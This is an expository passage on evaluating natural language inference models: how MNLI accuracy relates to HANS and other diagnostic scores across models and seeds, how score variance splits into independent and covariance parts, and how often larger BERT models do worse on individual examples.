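### Models of different size and design

The relationship between test accuracy and diagnostic accuracy changes when the models themselves differ. Zhou and colleagues report average scores over ten seeds for eight models. Two are versions of ESIM, one of which uses ELMo, an early method for giving a network pretrained representations of words. Another is XLNet, which is similar to BERT but has a different pretraining task.

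| Model | MNLI matched | HANS | Word overlap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 77.4% | 49.9% | 58.0% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 79.8% | 50.1% | 58.4% |
| BERT-base | 84.7% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| BERT-large | 86.6% | 72.4% | 64.5% |
| XLNet-base | 86.8% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.6% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| XLNet-large | 89.5% | 75.8% | 67.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0% | 75.9% | 63.1% |

The eight models rank almost identically on MNLI and HANS (ρ = 0.98), with only BERT-large and XLNet-base in the opposite order. The next table compares the correlations across the eight models, calculated from their average scores, with those across the 100 runs of BERT-large. Where a test has two versions, both columns use the mismatched one.

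| Test | 100 runs of BERT-large | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MNLI, mismatched | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| HANS | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Spelling errors | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Length mismatch | −0.03 | 1.00 |
| Antonyms | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Negation | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Word overlap | −0.07 | 0.67 |

Eight models is a small sample, and most of them are closely related. But Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, got a similar result with ten models trained only on MNLI. The models' scores on MNLI and HANS have a rank correlation of 0.93, and the six models with BERT-style pretraining rank in the same order on both.

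Among the other four models in that comparison, ESIM had the highest accuracy on MNLI (77.3%) but the lowest on HANS (49.8%). DAM, which ignores word order, scored seven points lower than ESIM on MNLI but 50.2% on HANS. ESIM's better design made it more accurate on ordinary pairs but not on HANS. SPINN also did slightly better than BERT on non-entailed subsequences, despite its lower MNLI score.

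The high correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy across models seems to come from pretraining. Larger networks pretrained on more text tend to do better on both tests, and MNLI accuracy indicates how much a model has benefited from the added size and text. Improving MNLI accuracy in some other way may not improve HANS accuracy at all.

### Restriction of range and noise

How can MNLI accuracy correlate with HANS accuracy at 0.98 across models and at 0.07 across runs? Much of the answer is restriction of range, the weakening of a correlation that occurs when the cases one compares hardly differ on one of the two measures. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the scores themselves rather than the ranks, can be written as

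$$r = b\,\frac{s_x}{s_y},$$

where *b* is the slope of the best-fitting line, *s*ₓ is the standard deviation of the test scores and *s*ᵧ that of the diagnostic scores. In the table of eight models, each additional point on MNLI goes with about 2.3 points on HANS. The standard deviations are 4.5 and 10.7 points, so *r* = 2.3 × 4.5 / 10.7, or about 0.97.

In the ten runs by Zhou and colleagues, the standard deviation was 0.17 points on MNLI and 1.78 points on HANS. If the same slope held among runs of BERT-large, the correlation would be 2.3 × 0.17 / 1.78, or 0.22. This figure is rough because the 100 runs differ from these ten in their pretraining and training data, but it lies within the interval of −0.14 to 0.27 around the observed 0.07. The weak correlation across seeds is therefore compatible with the strong relation across models. The runs differ so little on MNLI that even a steep relation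 would be hard to detect, and their HANS scores vary for many other reasons.

Noise weakens the correlation further. A run can score high because it produced a better model, or because the test set happens to contain few of the examples that the model gets wrong. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. Accuracy on the full test set varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the best quarter of the runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. The two halves contain the same kinds of image, so the near absence of a correlation cannot be due to their testing different abilities. Jordan estimates that the real quality of the runs varied by only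 about 0.03 points.

Language models sometimes behave in the same way. Jordan also fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, a small dataset for recognising paraphrases. BERT-base's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimate for unlimited test data was only 0.21, so little of the variation reflected real differences between the models. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so seeds that scored higher usually did produce better models. On MNLI, the figures of Zhou and colleagues imply that slightly more than half of the variance in BERT-base's matched accuracy comes from independent mistakes on single examples.

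Noise in the mismatched scores does not fully explain the correlation of 0.11. In the 100 runs of BERT-large, mismatched accuracy differed systematically between the five pretrained copies, while matched accuracy hardly did. A statistic comparing variation between copies with variation within them was 20.2 for the mismatched set and 1.7 for the matched set, where a value near 1 would mean the copy made no difference. Some copies apparently performed better on new genres, and their matched scores barely reflected this.

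Matched accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on either the mismatched set or HANS, but results vary much more between runs on HANS. For BERT-large, the standard deviation between runs was 1.78 points on HANS and 0.19 on the mismatched set, so the choice of run matters in practice for HANS but barely changes mismatched accuracy.

Image classifiers also vary more on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 of them on photographs, and their true accuracy varied by an estimated 0.03 points on similar photographs and 0.26 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The reason for this difference is unknown.

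### Accuracy on the line and its exceptions

Many researchers have plotted accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on unfamiliar data, with one point for each model. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) did this for a wide range of image classifiers. On several datasets, including satellite images and photographs of wildlife, the points lay close to a rising line. The correlation was weaker for some artificially distorted images and for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals.

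*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes several patterns besides a rising line when accuracy on unfamiliar data is plotted against accuracy on familiar data. A vertical line, where models score similarly on familiar data but very differently on unfamiliar data, is a sign of underspecification. A horizontal line at low accuracy means that the unfamiliar data are so different that no model does well on them. A falling line means that models do better on unfamiliar data only by doing worse on familiar data.

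How well MNLI accuracy predicts HANS accuracy depends on which models are compared. Among older networks, HANS accuracy stays at about 50% regardless of MNLI accuracy. Among pretrained models, it rises with MNLI accuracy. Across runs of a single model, HANS accuracy varies while MNLI accuracy stays nearly the same.

The choice of models can also hide a negative relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. Teney and colleagues took ten pretrained networks for Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds and for one to ten passes over the data. Within most of the ten groups, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals moved in opposite directions as the amount of training changed. When they pooled the groups and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the plot showed a vertical line and no sign of the trade-off. They found inverse patterns on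 four of five other datasets and in another team's published results for three NLI benchmarks.

Accuracy on new data can rise with test accuracy even when models rely on shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks do not test the shortcuts. If a misleading cue works as well in the new data as in the old, a model does not lose accuracy by relying on it. This cannot fully explain why accuracy on HANS rises with MNLI accuracy among pretrained models, because HANS was designed to break the link between word overlap and entailment. A possible explanation is that pretraining helps models learn from the few MNLI examples that break this link, as in the experiments by Tu and colleagues, which would improve both scores.

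The relation on HANS also looks more like a curve than a line. Accuracy stays at about 50% for models below 80% on MNLI, then rises by roughly 25 percentage points as MNLI accuracy goes from 80% to 90%. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) found similar curves between accuracy on the majority and the minority of examples within a dataset. The curvature increased when they strengthened the misleading cue in the training data. Non-entailed pairs with full word overlap are such a minority in MNLI. A straight line fitted to a few strong models would therefore mispredict the accuracy of weak ones.

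Accuracy on a diagnostic set as a whole can rise with test accuracy even when accuracy on parts of the set does not. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method to search for such parts and found them in widely used benchmarks. The same problem arises with the three groups of HANS pairs. Juneja and colleagues found that MNLI accuracy correlated positively with accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs but negatively with accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs.

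Larger models can do much better on one of these groups than on the others. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion weights. Among models that reached at least 85% on a standard test, the best scores were 98.9% on the lexical overlap group, 71.2% on constituents and 70.3% on subsequences. These scores include the entailed pairs. If the best models got nearly all of those right, they got more than half of the non-entailed constituent and subsequence pairs wrong, despite scoring about 92% on the standard test.

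Models did not need to be large to do well on lexical overlap. DeBERTa-v3-base, with 184 million weights, reached 98.5% after training on MNLI, while T5-11B, which is about sixty times larger, reached 98.9% after training on SNLI. The training data may matter more for the other two HANS groups. Gupta and colleagues also trained T5-11B on WANLI, a newer dataset that crowd workers and a language model produced together. The model scored only 78.3% on WANLI's test set but did not fall far below that on any of the three HANS groups. Standard test accuracy is therefore a poor basis for comparing models trained on different datasets.

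Boglioni and colleagues found that model family also matters. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs, after training on 128 examples. There are two labels, so guessing gives 50% throughout.

| Model | MNLI, trained on MNLI | HANS, trained on MNLI | SNLI, trained on SNLI | HANS, trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 81.6% | 51.7% | 94.2% | 51.4% |
| OPT 6.7B | 84.7% | 55.5% | 94.3% | 54.9% |
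| OPT 13B | 87.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% | 53.4% |
| OPT 30B | 89.0% | 59.3% | 96.1% | 58.8% |
| OLMo2 7B | 75.1% | 52.7% | 90.6% | 61.8% |
| OLMo2 13B | 61.2% | 51.3% | 80.4% | 57.3% |
| OLMo2 32B | 87.4% | 61.5% | 98.0% | 66.7% |

The rank correlation between accuracy on the standard test and accuracy on HANS is 0.93 for the models trained on MNLI, but only 0.29 for those trained on SNLI. Within each family, models that do better on SNLI tend to do better on HANS. But the OLMo2 models do better on HANS than OPT models with similar or higher SNLI accuracy, which nearly cancels this trend when the families are combined. OLMo2 7B, for example, is less accurate than every OPT model on SNLI but more accurate than all of them on HANS.

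The HANS scores vary by several points between runs, so some of the closer comparisons are uncertain. But the same difference between the families appears on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in word order. The OPT models scored between 46% and 51%, and the OLMo2 models between 55% and 70%. Boglioni and colleagues could not determine whether the test sets were in either family's pretraining data.

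### Choosing a model by its test score

A difference of several points on MNLI is good evidence about accuracy on HANS when the models had the same training data and similar pretraining. Given the slope across the eight models in the table, a lead of three points on MNLI corresponds to about seven on HANS. A small lead is weak evidence. For example, XLNet-base beats BERT-large by 0.2 points on MNLI but trails it by six on HANS.

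If scores across runs with different seeds follow a bell curve, the best of 100 runs lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.07 between MNLI and HANS accuracy and a standard deviation of 1.78 points on HANS, the run with the highest MNLI accuracy should beat the average run on HANS by 2.5 × 0.07 × 1.78, or about 0.3 points. With a correlation of 0.27, the top of the interval, the gain would be only 1.2 points. The run with the highest HANS accuracy would be about 4.5 points above the HANS average.

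The alternative is to select models by their accuracy on diagnostic examples. Zhou and colleagues tried this with BERT-base, using 80% of each diagnostic set to choose a checkpoint and the remaining 20% to test it. The table compares these checkpoints with those chosen by MNLI accuracy.

| Diagnostic set | Chosen by MNLI accuracy | Chosen by diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 41.1% | 48.2% |
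| Word overlap | 59.9% | 66.0% |
| Antonyms | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| HANS | 61.6% | 64.3% |
| Negation | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| Length mismatch | 81.9% | 81.7% |

Selecting by MNLI accuracy rather than on diagnostic examples thus lowered scores by six or seven points on two of the tests and made almost no difference on others. Selecting on diagnostic examples did not reliably reduce variation between seeds. On the word overlap test, the standard deviation rose from 0.9 to 2.7 points.

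These gains are also narrower than they seem. The examples used for selection resemble those used for testing, and in HANS they come from the same templates, so the chosen checkpoint may be better only at those sentence patterns. Zhou and colleagues warn that diagnostic sets are easy to overfit and advise against using them as benchmarks. A run chosen for its HANS score is also unlikely to do much better on the other diagnostic sets, because HANS scores correlated with scores on those sets at 0.2 at most across the 100 runs of BERT-large. Someone who needs a model to handle negation, numbers and passives would have to test it on each.

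## Why diagnostic scores vary so much, and how to read them

When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with ten seeds, its accuracy varied six times as much on HANS as on MNLI, even though HANS has 30,000 examples, three times as many as the matched MNLI development set. Models tend to get many HANS examples right or wrong together, so a single difference between two runs can change thousands of answers. Lucky and unlucky answers then have less chance to cancel out, which is how a larger test should give steadier scores.

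### Variances and covariances

Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if a run gets example *i* right and 0 otherwise. The run's accuracy on *N* examples is the average of these values. If a share *p*ᵢ of all runs get example *i* right, the variance of *C*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). This variance is zero if all the runs agree and largest, at 0.25, if half of them get the example right.

A run's distance from the mean accuracy is the average of its distances on the single examples:

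$$\mathrm{Acc} - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Acc}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i - p_i).$$

Squaring this sum multiplies each example's distance by itself and by every other example's distance. Averaged over seeds, the product of a distance with itself is a variance. The product for two different examples is their covariance, which is positive if runs tend to get both right or both wrong. Each combination of two examples appears twice, so

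$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i,C_j).$$

The sum of variances is called the independent part because it is all that remains if the examples are independent of each other. The rest is the covariance part.

If a test has four examples and half of the runs get each one right, the mean accuracy is 50%, however the examples are related. The independent part of the variance is 4 × 0.25 / 16 = 0.0625. The four examples form six pairs, so if each run gets either all four right or all four wrong, the covariance part is 2 × 6 × 0.25 / 16 = 0.1875.

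| Relation between the four examples | Independent part | Covariance part | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 25 points |
| All right or all wrong together | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 50 points |
| Two are right exactly when the other two are wrong | 0.0625 | −0.0625 | 0 | 0 points |

If results on the four examples are independent, only one run in 16 gets all four right. If each run gets the examples either all right or all wrong, half of the runs score 100% and the other half score 0%. In the last row, every run scores 50%, although the answer to each example changes between runs.

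Zhou and colleagues report the square roots of these quantities, in percentage points, so the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total. On MNLI, BERT-base had a total deviation of 0.24, with an independent part of 0.18 and a covariance part of 0.16. On HANS, the total was 1.51, the independent part 0.10 and the covariance part 1.51. Single answers thus contributed less variance on HANS than on MNLI, and almost all of the variation on HANS came from answers to different examples changing together.

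This variation reflects real differences between runs, not just the particular examples in the test. Jordan proved that the covariance part of the variance, multiplied by *N*/(*N* − 1), is an unbiased estimate of how much the runs would vary on unlimited similar examples. A run that beats another by three points on HANS would therefore keep nearly all of that lead on new examples from the same templates. It might not keep the lead on other sentence patterns, since the thirty subcases cover only a small selection of English constructions.

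### The effective size of a test

If the examples in a test were independent, the variance of the accuracy would be the average variance of a single example divided by *N*. From the variance that actually occurs, one can work out how many independent examples would produce it:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\left(\frac{\text{independent part}}{\text{total deviation}}\right)^2 = 30{,}000\times\left(\frac{0.10}{1.51}\right)^2 \approx 130.$$

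Scores on the 30,000 HANS examples vary between seeds about as much as scores on 130 independent examples would. Zhou and colleagues do not make this estimate, and ten runs are too few to make it precise. If the scores follow a bell curve, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 280. The table applies the same formula to their figures for other tests, including EQUATE, a benchmark for reasoning about quantities in which some sentences come from real sources and others are generated by rules.

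| Test | Examples | Total deviation | Independent part | Covariance part | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 5,500 |
| SNLI, hard examples | 3,261 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1,800 |
| EQUATE, real sources | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 1,100 |
| Word overlap test | 9,815 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 440 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 130 |
| EQUATE, generated | 8,318 | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 | 70 |

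Both halves of EQUATE concern quantities. The half drawn from real sources is smaller but has a far larger effective size, so difficulty alone does not explain the instability.

Covariance can dominate the variance of a score even when the examples are only weakly related. On HANS, the average covariance between two examples is less than 1% of the average variance of a single example, but the 30,000 examples form 450 million pairs, so the covariances add up to more than the variances. For the same reason, generating more examples would not help. As a test grows, the independent part of the variance shrinks towards zero, but the covariance part settles at the average covariance. With 300,000 examples from the same templates, the deviation on HANS would still be about 1.5 points.

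The effect is more extreme within single subcases. Across the hundred runs of McCoy and colleagues, accuracy on subject-object swaps had a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. With that mean, independent examples would give a standard deviation this large only if there were about five of them, but HANS has 1,000 swaps.

### Templates and varied sentences

Examples from one HANS template differ only in their nouns and verbs. If a run has learned to use word order in sentences like *The judge called the lawyer*, it will probably do so whichever nouns and verbs appear. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern when they measured how strongly BERT's answers to different examples were correlated during training. On MNLI, the correlations were low throughout. On HANS, which is sorted by template, strongly correlated examples formed clear blocks that matched the templates.

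Zhou and colleagues also looked for the two HANS examples with the highest covariance. In one, *Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited* entails *The author encouraged the lawyer*. In the other, *The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager* does not entail *The senators supported the manager*. Their covariance is 0.278, the highest possible with ten runs, because BERT got both right in the same five runs and both wrong in the other five. Zhou and colleagues attribute the match to similar syntax and vocabulary, but this pair is weaker evidence than the blocks. There are only 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten, so among 30,000 examples some are bound to match by chance.

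Like templates, the two basins that Juneja and colleagues found among the hundred runs would make answers change together. This effect would extend across several templates, because the word-matching runs do badly on all kinds of non-entailed overlap.

A diagnostic set can avoid much of this instability by using varied sentences. *CONJNLI* (Saha, Nie and Bansal, 2020) tests inferences about *and*, *or*, *but* and *nor* with sentences from Wikipedia. A parser found the two phrases joined by a conjunction, and a program then removed, added or replaced one of them. Two experts labelled the results, and only the 1,623 examples on which they agreed were kept. These examples often require more than simple logic. For example, an album with a running time of *9 minutes and 9 seconds* does not have a running time of 9 minutes, although *A and B* normally entails *A*.

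RoBERTa, trained on MNLI with ten seeds, averaged 64.5% on the 623 development examples. The total deviation was 0.59 points, with an independent part of 0.49 and a covariance part of 0.22. The squares of the two parts do not quite add up to the square of the total, but the independent part is clearly larger. By the formula above, the effective size is over 400, about three times that of HANS, with a fiftieth as many examples. The comparison is rough because the HANS figure is for BERT.

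Stable scores do not mean that a model has learned the construction. In 100 of their examples, Saha and colleagues replaced *and* with *either ... or* and changed the labels to match. RoBERTa had got most of the original examples right, but its answers never changed after the replacement. Zhou and colleagues found that ESIM's deviation on HANS was only 0.15 points, because it scored about 50% in every run.

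Varied sentences also make errors harder to trace. A wrong answer to a Wikipedia sentence could come from a conjunction, a quantifier, an unfamiliar name or the length of the sentence. Templates make it much easier to tell which construction caused the error. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend making diagnostic sets more diverse without losing their focus on one phenomenon.

### Choosing models on diagnostic examples

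Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy on part of HANS did little to reduce the instability. When Zhou and colleagues tried it, BERT's mean accuracy rose by nearly three points, but the standard deviation between runs only fell from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

Published scores are also harder to compare because HANS has no separate development set, so researchers may choose settings using the test data. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) proposed a training method that gives less weight to examples a simple shortcut model already gets right. One setting controls how much the weight is reduced. With its default value, BERT scored 69.3% on HANS, compared with 61.9% after ordinary training. The researchers then tried five values and kept the one that worked best on HANS, which raised the score to 72.0%. Tuning on the test data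 therefore accounted for more than a quarter of the 10-point gain over ordinary training. They tuned this way only to make a fair comparison with a competing method that had also been tuned on the test data.

### Scores by label and construction

Half the examples in HANS are entailment, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. An overall score of 64% may therefore mean near-perfect accuracy on that half and 29% on the other. Rajaee and colleagues report accuracy on each half for several ways of training BERT-base, with three seeds each. One method, product of experts, combines BERT's predictions during training with those of a weak model that has learned the shortcuts, so that BERT is less likely to learn them too.

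| Training | HANS, all | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 passes | 63.9% | 98.5% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary, 20 passes | 65.8% | 99.0% | 32.6% |
| Product of experts | 66.9% | 71.6% | 62.2% |

The last two rows differ by only one point overall, but the models behave very differently. After 20 passes, BERT still accepted most invalid hypotheses. With product of experts, it rejected most of them but also more than a quarter of the valid ones.

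The overall score is useful because its excess over 50% indicates how well a model distinguishes valid from invalid hypotheses. A model that answers "entailment" for a fixed share of examples, regardless of whether the hypothesis follows, averages 50% over the entailed and non-entailed halves, whatever that share is. By this measure, product of experts improved BERT by only three points. It also reduced how often BERT answered "entailment", from 85% of the examples to 55%. The overall score doesn't show this shift, which accounts for most of the 33-point rise in the non-entailed score and could be mistaken for a better understanding of syntax if that score were reported alone.

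*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) instead reports a separate F1 score for each label, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 67 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment, so the failure is obvious.

Even within one label, accuracy can differ between constructions in ways an average doesn't show. Four constructions occur in both halves of the lexical overlap group, and the table gives their mean accuracy across McCoy and colleagues' hundred runs.

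| Construction | Entailed | Not entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 100% | 41% | 70.5% |
| Relative clause | 99% | 33% | 66% |
| Conjunction | 83% | 45% | 64% |
| Passive | 100% | 1% | 50.5% |

Accuracy on the non-entailed examples was highest for conjunctions, but BERT distinguished valid from invalid hypotheses better with prepositional phrases. It hardly distinguished them with passives. Averages can mislead in the same way on more varied tests. RoBERTa scored 65.5% on the test portion of ConjNLI, but Saha and colleagues found that it scored 81% on sentences with *but* and 60% on those with *or*.

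A useful report on HANS gives accuracy for each subcase and label, with the mean, range and standard deviation over many runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend also reporting the independent and covariance parts of the variance. The independent part measures how much a model's answers to individual examples vary between runs. A large covariance part suggests that the model processes many examples in similar ways.

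The number of runs matters more than the number of examples. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 2.1 points with one run of each method and 0.7 points with ten. For the non-entailed overlap group, where the standard deviation across the hundred runs was 12 points, the standard errors are 17 and 5 points, so a five-point gain would be unconvincing even with ten runs of each method.

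### Gaps in the data and weaknesses of the model

A score that stays low across runs may reflect a gap in the training data or a weakness of the model. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, 2019) proposed a way to distinguish the two. They take a model trained on the original dataset, continue training it on a small number of diagnostic examples, then measure its accuracy on new examples from both datasets. They applied this procedure to ESIM and DA, using five of the tests that Naik and colleagues built from MNLI.

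| Effect of the extra training | Interpretation | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnostic score rises to near the original score, which stays high | The original data lacked such examples | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes much | The model itself has a weakness | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their cues or label shares | Numerical reasoning |

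On the word overlap and negation tests, ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MNLI training set, to close more than 90% of the gap. On spelling errors, little changed even when the researchers gave ESIM access to the letters in each word. The length mismatch result is less informative because ESIM started only 2.5 points below its MNLI score.

On numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed ESIM's gap completely, although a network is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found that three rules, none of which requires comparing two numbers, label 82% of this test correctly. The rules label a pair "contradiction" if neither sentence contains *more than* or *less than*, "neutral" if the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, and "entailment" otherwise. The models probably learned something similar, which would also explain why their MNLI accuracy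 fell.

The procedure works badly when one label dominates. In the antonym test by Naik and colleagues, every example is a contradiction, so a model can get a perfect score by learning to give that answer every time. The original score can also fall because of how the researchers train the model. When Saha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 15,000 automatically labelled conjunction examples, its MNLI accuracy fell from 87.6% to 76.6%. When they mixed in an equal number of MNLI examples, it fell only to 86.9%, and accuracy on ConjNLI was also slightly higher.

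When extra training closes the gap, it is also unclear what the model has learned, because the new test examples come from the same source as the extra training examples. The model may have learned the construction or only the peculiarities of the dataset, like the network that learned to ignore *and false is not true* but not *green is not red*. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, therefore varied one property at a time between the extra training examples and the test.

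They studied two kinds of inference with BERT-base, the dative alternation and numerical comparison. In the dative alternation, *lend Italy some of their land* means the same as *lend some of their land to Italy*. They created contradictions by deleting the thing lent, which leaves *lend Italy*, where Italy itself is being lent. In numerical comparison, *more than 7 years* entails *more than 2 years*, for example. They turned MNLI premises into templates, had crowd workers supply several phrases for each slot, and combined the phrases to produce 91,000 dative examples and 602,000 numerical ones.

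After training on MNLI alone, BERT got 99.9% of the dative entailments right but only 2.3% of the contradictions, as one would expect from a model that relies on word overlap. It scored 39.8% on the numerical examples and almost never answered "neutral". After further training on 4,000 dative examples, its accuracy on the contradictions reached about 90%. The numerical task needed about 10,000 examples for a large improvement, and accuracy was nearly perfect with 100,000. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, both failures came from gaps in MNLI.

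The controlled tests supported this conclusion for datives, with one qualification. BERT did about equally well on verbs that were not in the extra training, so it had not just memorised facts about *lend*. But when trained only on short, simple sentences, it did worse on complex ones than when trained on complex sentences, which also worked for simple ones. Varying the sentence structure would therefore be a better way to fill this gap in the data than varying the verbs.

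The controlled tests reversed the conclusion for numbers. Accuracy depended heavily on the range of the numbers and little on sentence complexity. Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49, then tested it on that range, on 60 to 79 and on 200 to 299. Even after 20,000 examples, accuracy stayed below 70% on the two new ranges, while it was much higher on the original one. They suggest that BERT mostly memorised which number in each pair is larger. This would not be hard, because the numbers from 30 to 49 form only 190 pairs.

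Rozen and colleagues conclude that BERT has an inherent weakness with numbers. Their experiment shows that BERT did not learn a general rule from these examples, but fitting numbers between 30 and 49 does not require a rule that works for 250. Training on several separate ranges and testing on another would be a fairer test of whether BERT can learn a general rule.

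## Accuracy on individual examples as models grow

BERT-large scores higher than BERT-base on both MNLI and HANS, but it could still do worse on some examples. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tried to count those examples. In earlier work, larger pretrained models had consistently done better on unfamiliar data, but Sagawa and colleagues (2020) had found that larger networks without pretraining did worse on rare subgroups.

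Zhong and colleagues pretrained BERT in five sizes, with ten seeds for each size. They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, giving 50 models of each size for each of three tasks: MNLI, recognising duplicate questions from Quora, and judging whether phrases from film reviews are positive. To save computing time, they pretrained on shorter passages than Google did, so their base and large models score 2 to 3 points below Google's released models on MNLI.

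| Size | Layers | MNLI accuracy | Examples that differ, new fine-tuning seed | Examples that differ, new pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 4 | 74.3% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Small | 4 | 76.7% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Medium | 8 | 78.9% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Base | 12 | 81.2% | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| Large | 24 | 83.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |

One BERT-large model gets 4.5% of MNLI examples wrong that one BERT-base model gets right, which is no more than chance would produce between two models of the same size. The larger model does better on 7% of examples. Two BERT-base models with different fine-tuning seeds differ on about 8% of examples, but their accuracies differ by only 0.1 points, so each must be right on roughly 4% of examples that the other gets wrong. If the pretraining seed changes too, that figure is about 5%.

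### Instance accuracy and mixed groups

The remedy is to compare many runs. Zhong and colleagues define the instance accuracy of example *i* for size *s* as the share of all possible training runs of that size that get the example right:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_i^s = \mathbb{E}_{P,F}\,[c_i^s].$$

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the average is over pretraining seeds *P* and fine-tuning seeds *F*. An example decays if its instance accuracy is lower at the larger model size, and the decaying fraction is the share of examples that decay.

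With a limited number of runs, accuracy on some examples will seem to fall as models grow, just by chance. Suppose a smaller and a larger model each get an example right half the time. In ten runs of each, the larger model has a 41% chance of scoring lower on that example, and a 6% chance of scoring lower by at least 40 percentage points.

To measure this luck, Zhong and colleagues split the runs a second way. Group A contains half of the small models and half of the large ones, and group B contains the rest. Both groups have the same mix of model sizes, so any difference between them on an example is due to chance. The table shows five invented examples with four runs of each size. Group A is runs 1 and 2 of each size.

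| Example | Small, runs 1–2 | Small, runs 3–4 | Large, runs 1–2 | Large, runs 3–4 | Large minus small | Group A minus group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 right | 2 right | 0 right | 0 right | −100 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 2 right | 1 right | 0 right | 1 right | −50 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 1 right | 2 right | 0 right | 1 right | −50 points | −50 points |
| 4 | 2 right | 2 right | 2 right | 2 right | 0 points | 0 points |
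| 5 | 0 right | 1 right | 2 right | 2 right | +75 points | −25 points |

Three of the five examples show a loss of at least 50 points between the sizes, and one shows such a loss between the mixed groups. Subtracting gives an estimate that at least two of the five, or 40%, really decay. The method does not identify which two. Examples 2 and 3 have the same score for each size, and only the way the runs fell into groups distinguishes them. Five examples are also far too few in practice, because the bound holds only on average:

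$$\text{decaying fraction} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat{D}(t) - D'(t)\bigr].$$

*D̂*(*t*) is the share of examples whose difference in accuracy between the sizes is *t* or lower, and *D′*(*t*) is the same share for the mixed groups. The method works because only decaying examples can add to *D̂*(*t*) − *D′*(*t*) on average, and each counts at most once. When the larger size is at least as good on an example, comparing the sizes puts all the better runs on the large side, while mixing spreads them over both groups. An apparent loss is then at least as likely between the mixed groups as between the sizes, so the example adds nothing to *D̂*(*t*) − *D′*(*t*) on average.

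The classical alternative tests every example separately and corrects for the number of tests. With few runs, no single example can give a significant result. Given two pretrained networks of each size, this method found no decay between mini and large, while the mixed groups gave a minimum of 1.9%.

### How many examples decay

The proof requires independent runs, but the five models fine-tuned from each pretrained network are not independent. Zhong and colleagues therefore combined the five into one ensemble, leaving ten independent sets of predictions for each model size. On MNLI, accuracy fell by at least 40 points from mini to large on 4.22% of examples, compared with 0.35% for the mixed groups. The difference is 3.87%, so BERT-large is worse than BERT-mini on at least about 4% of examples, although its average accuracy is nearly 10 points higher.

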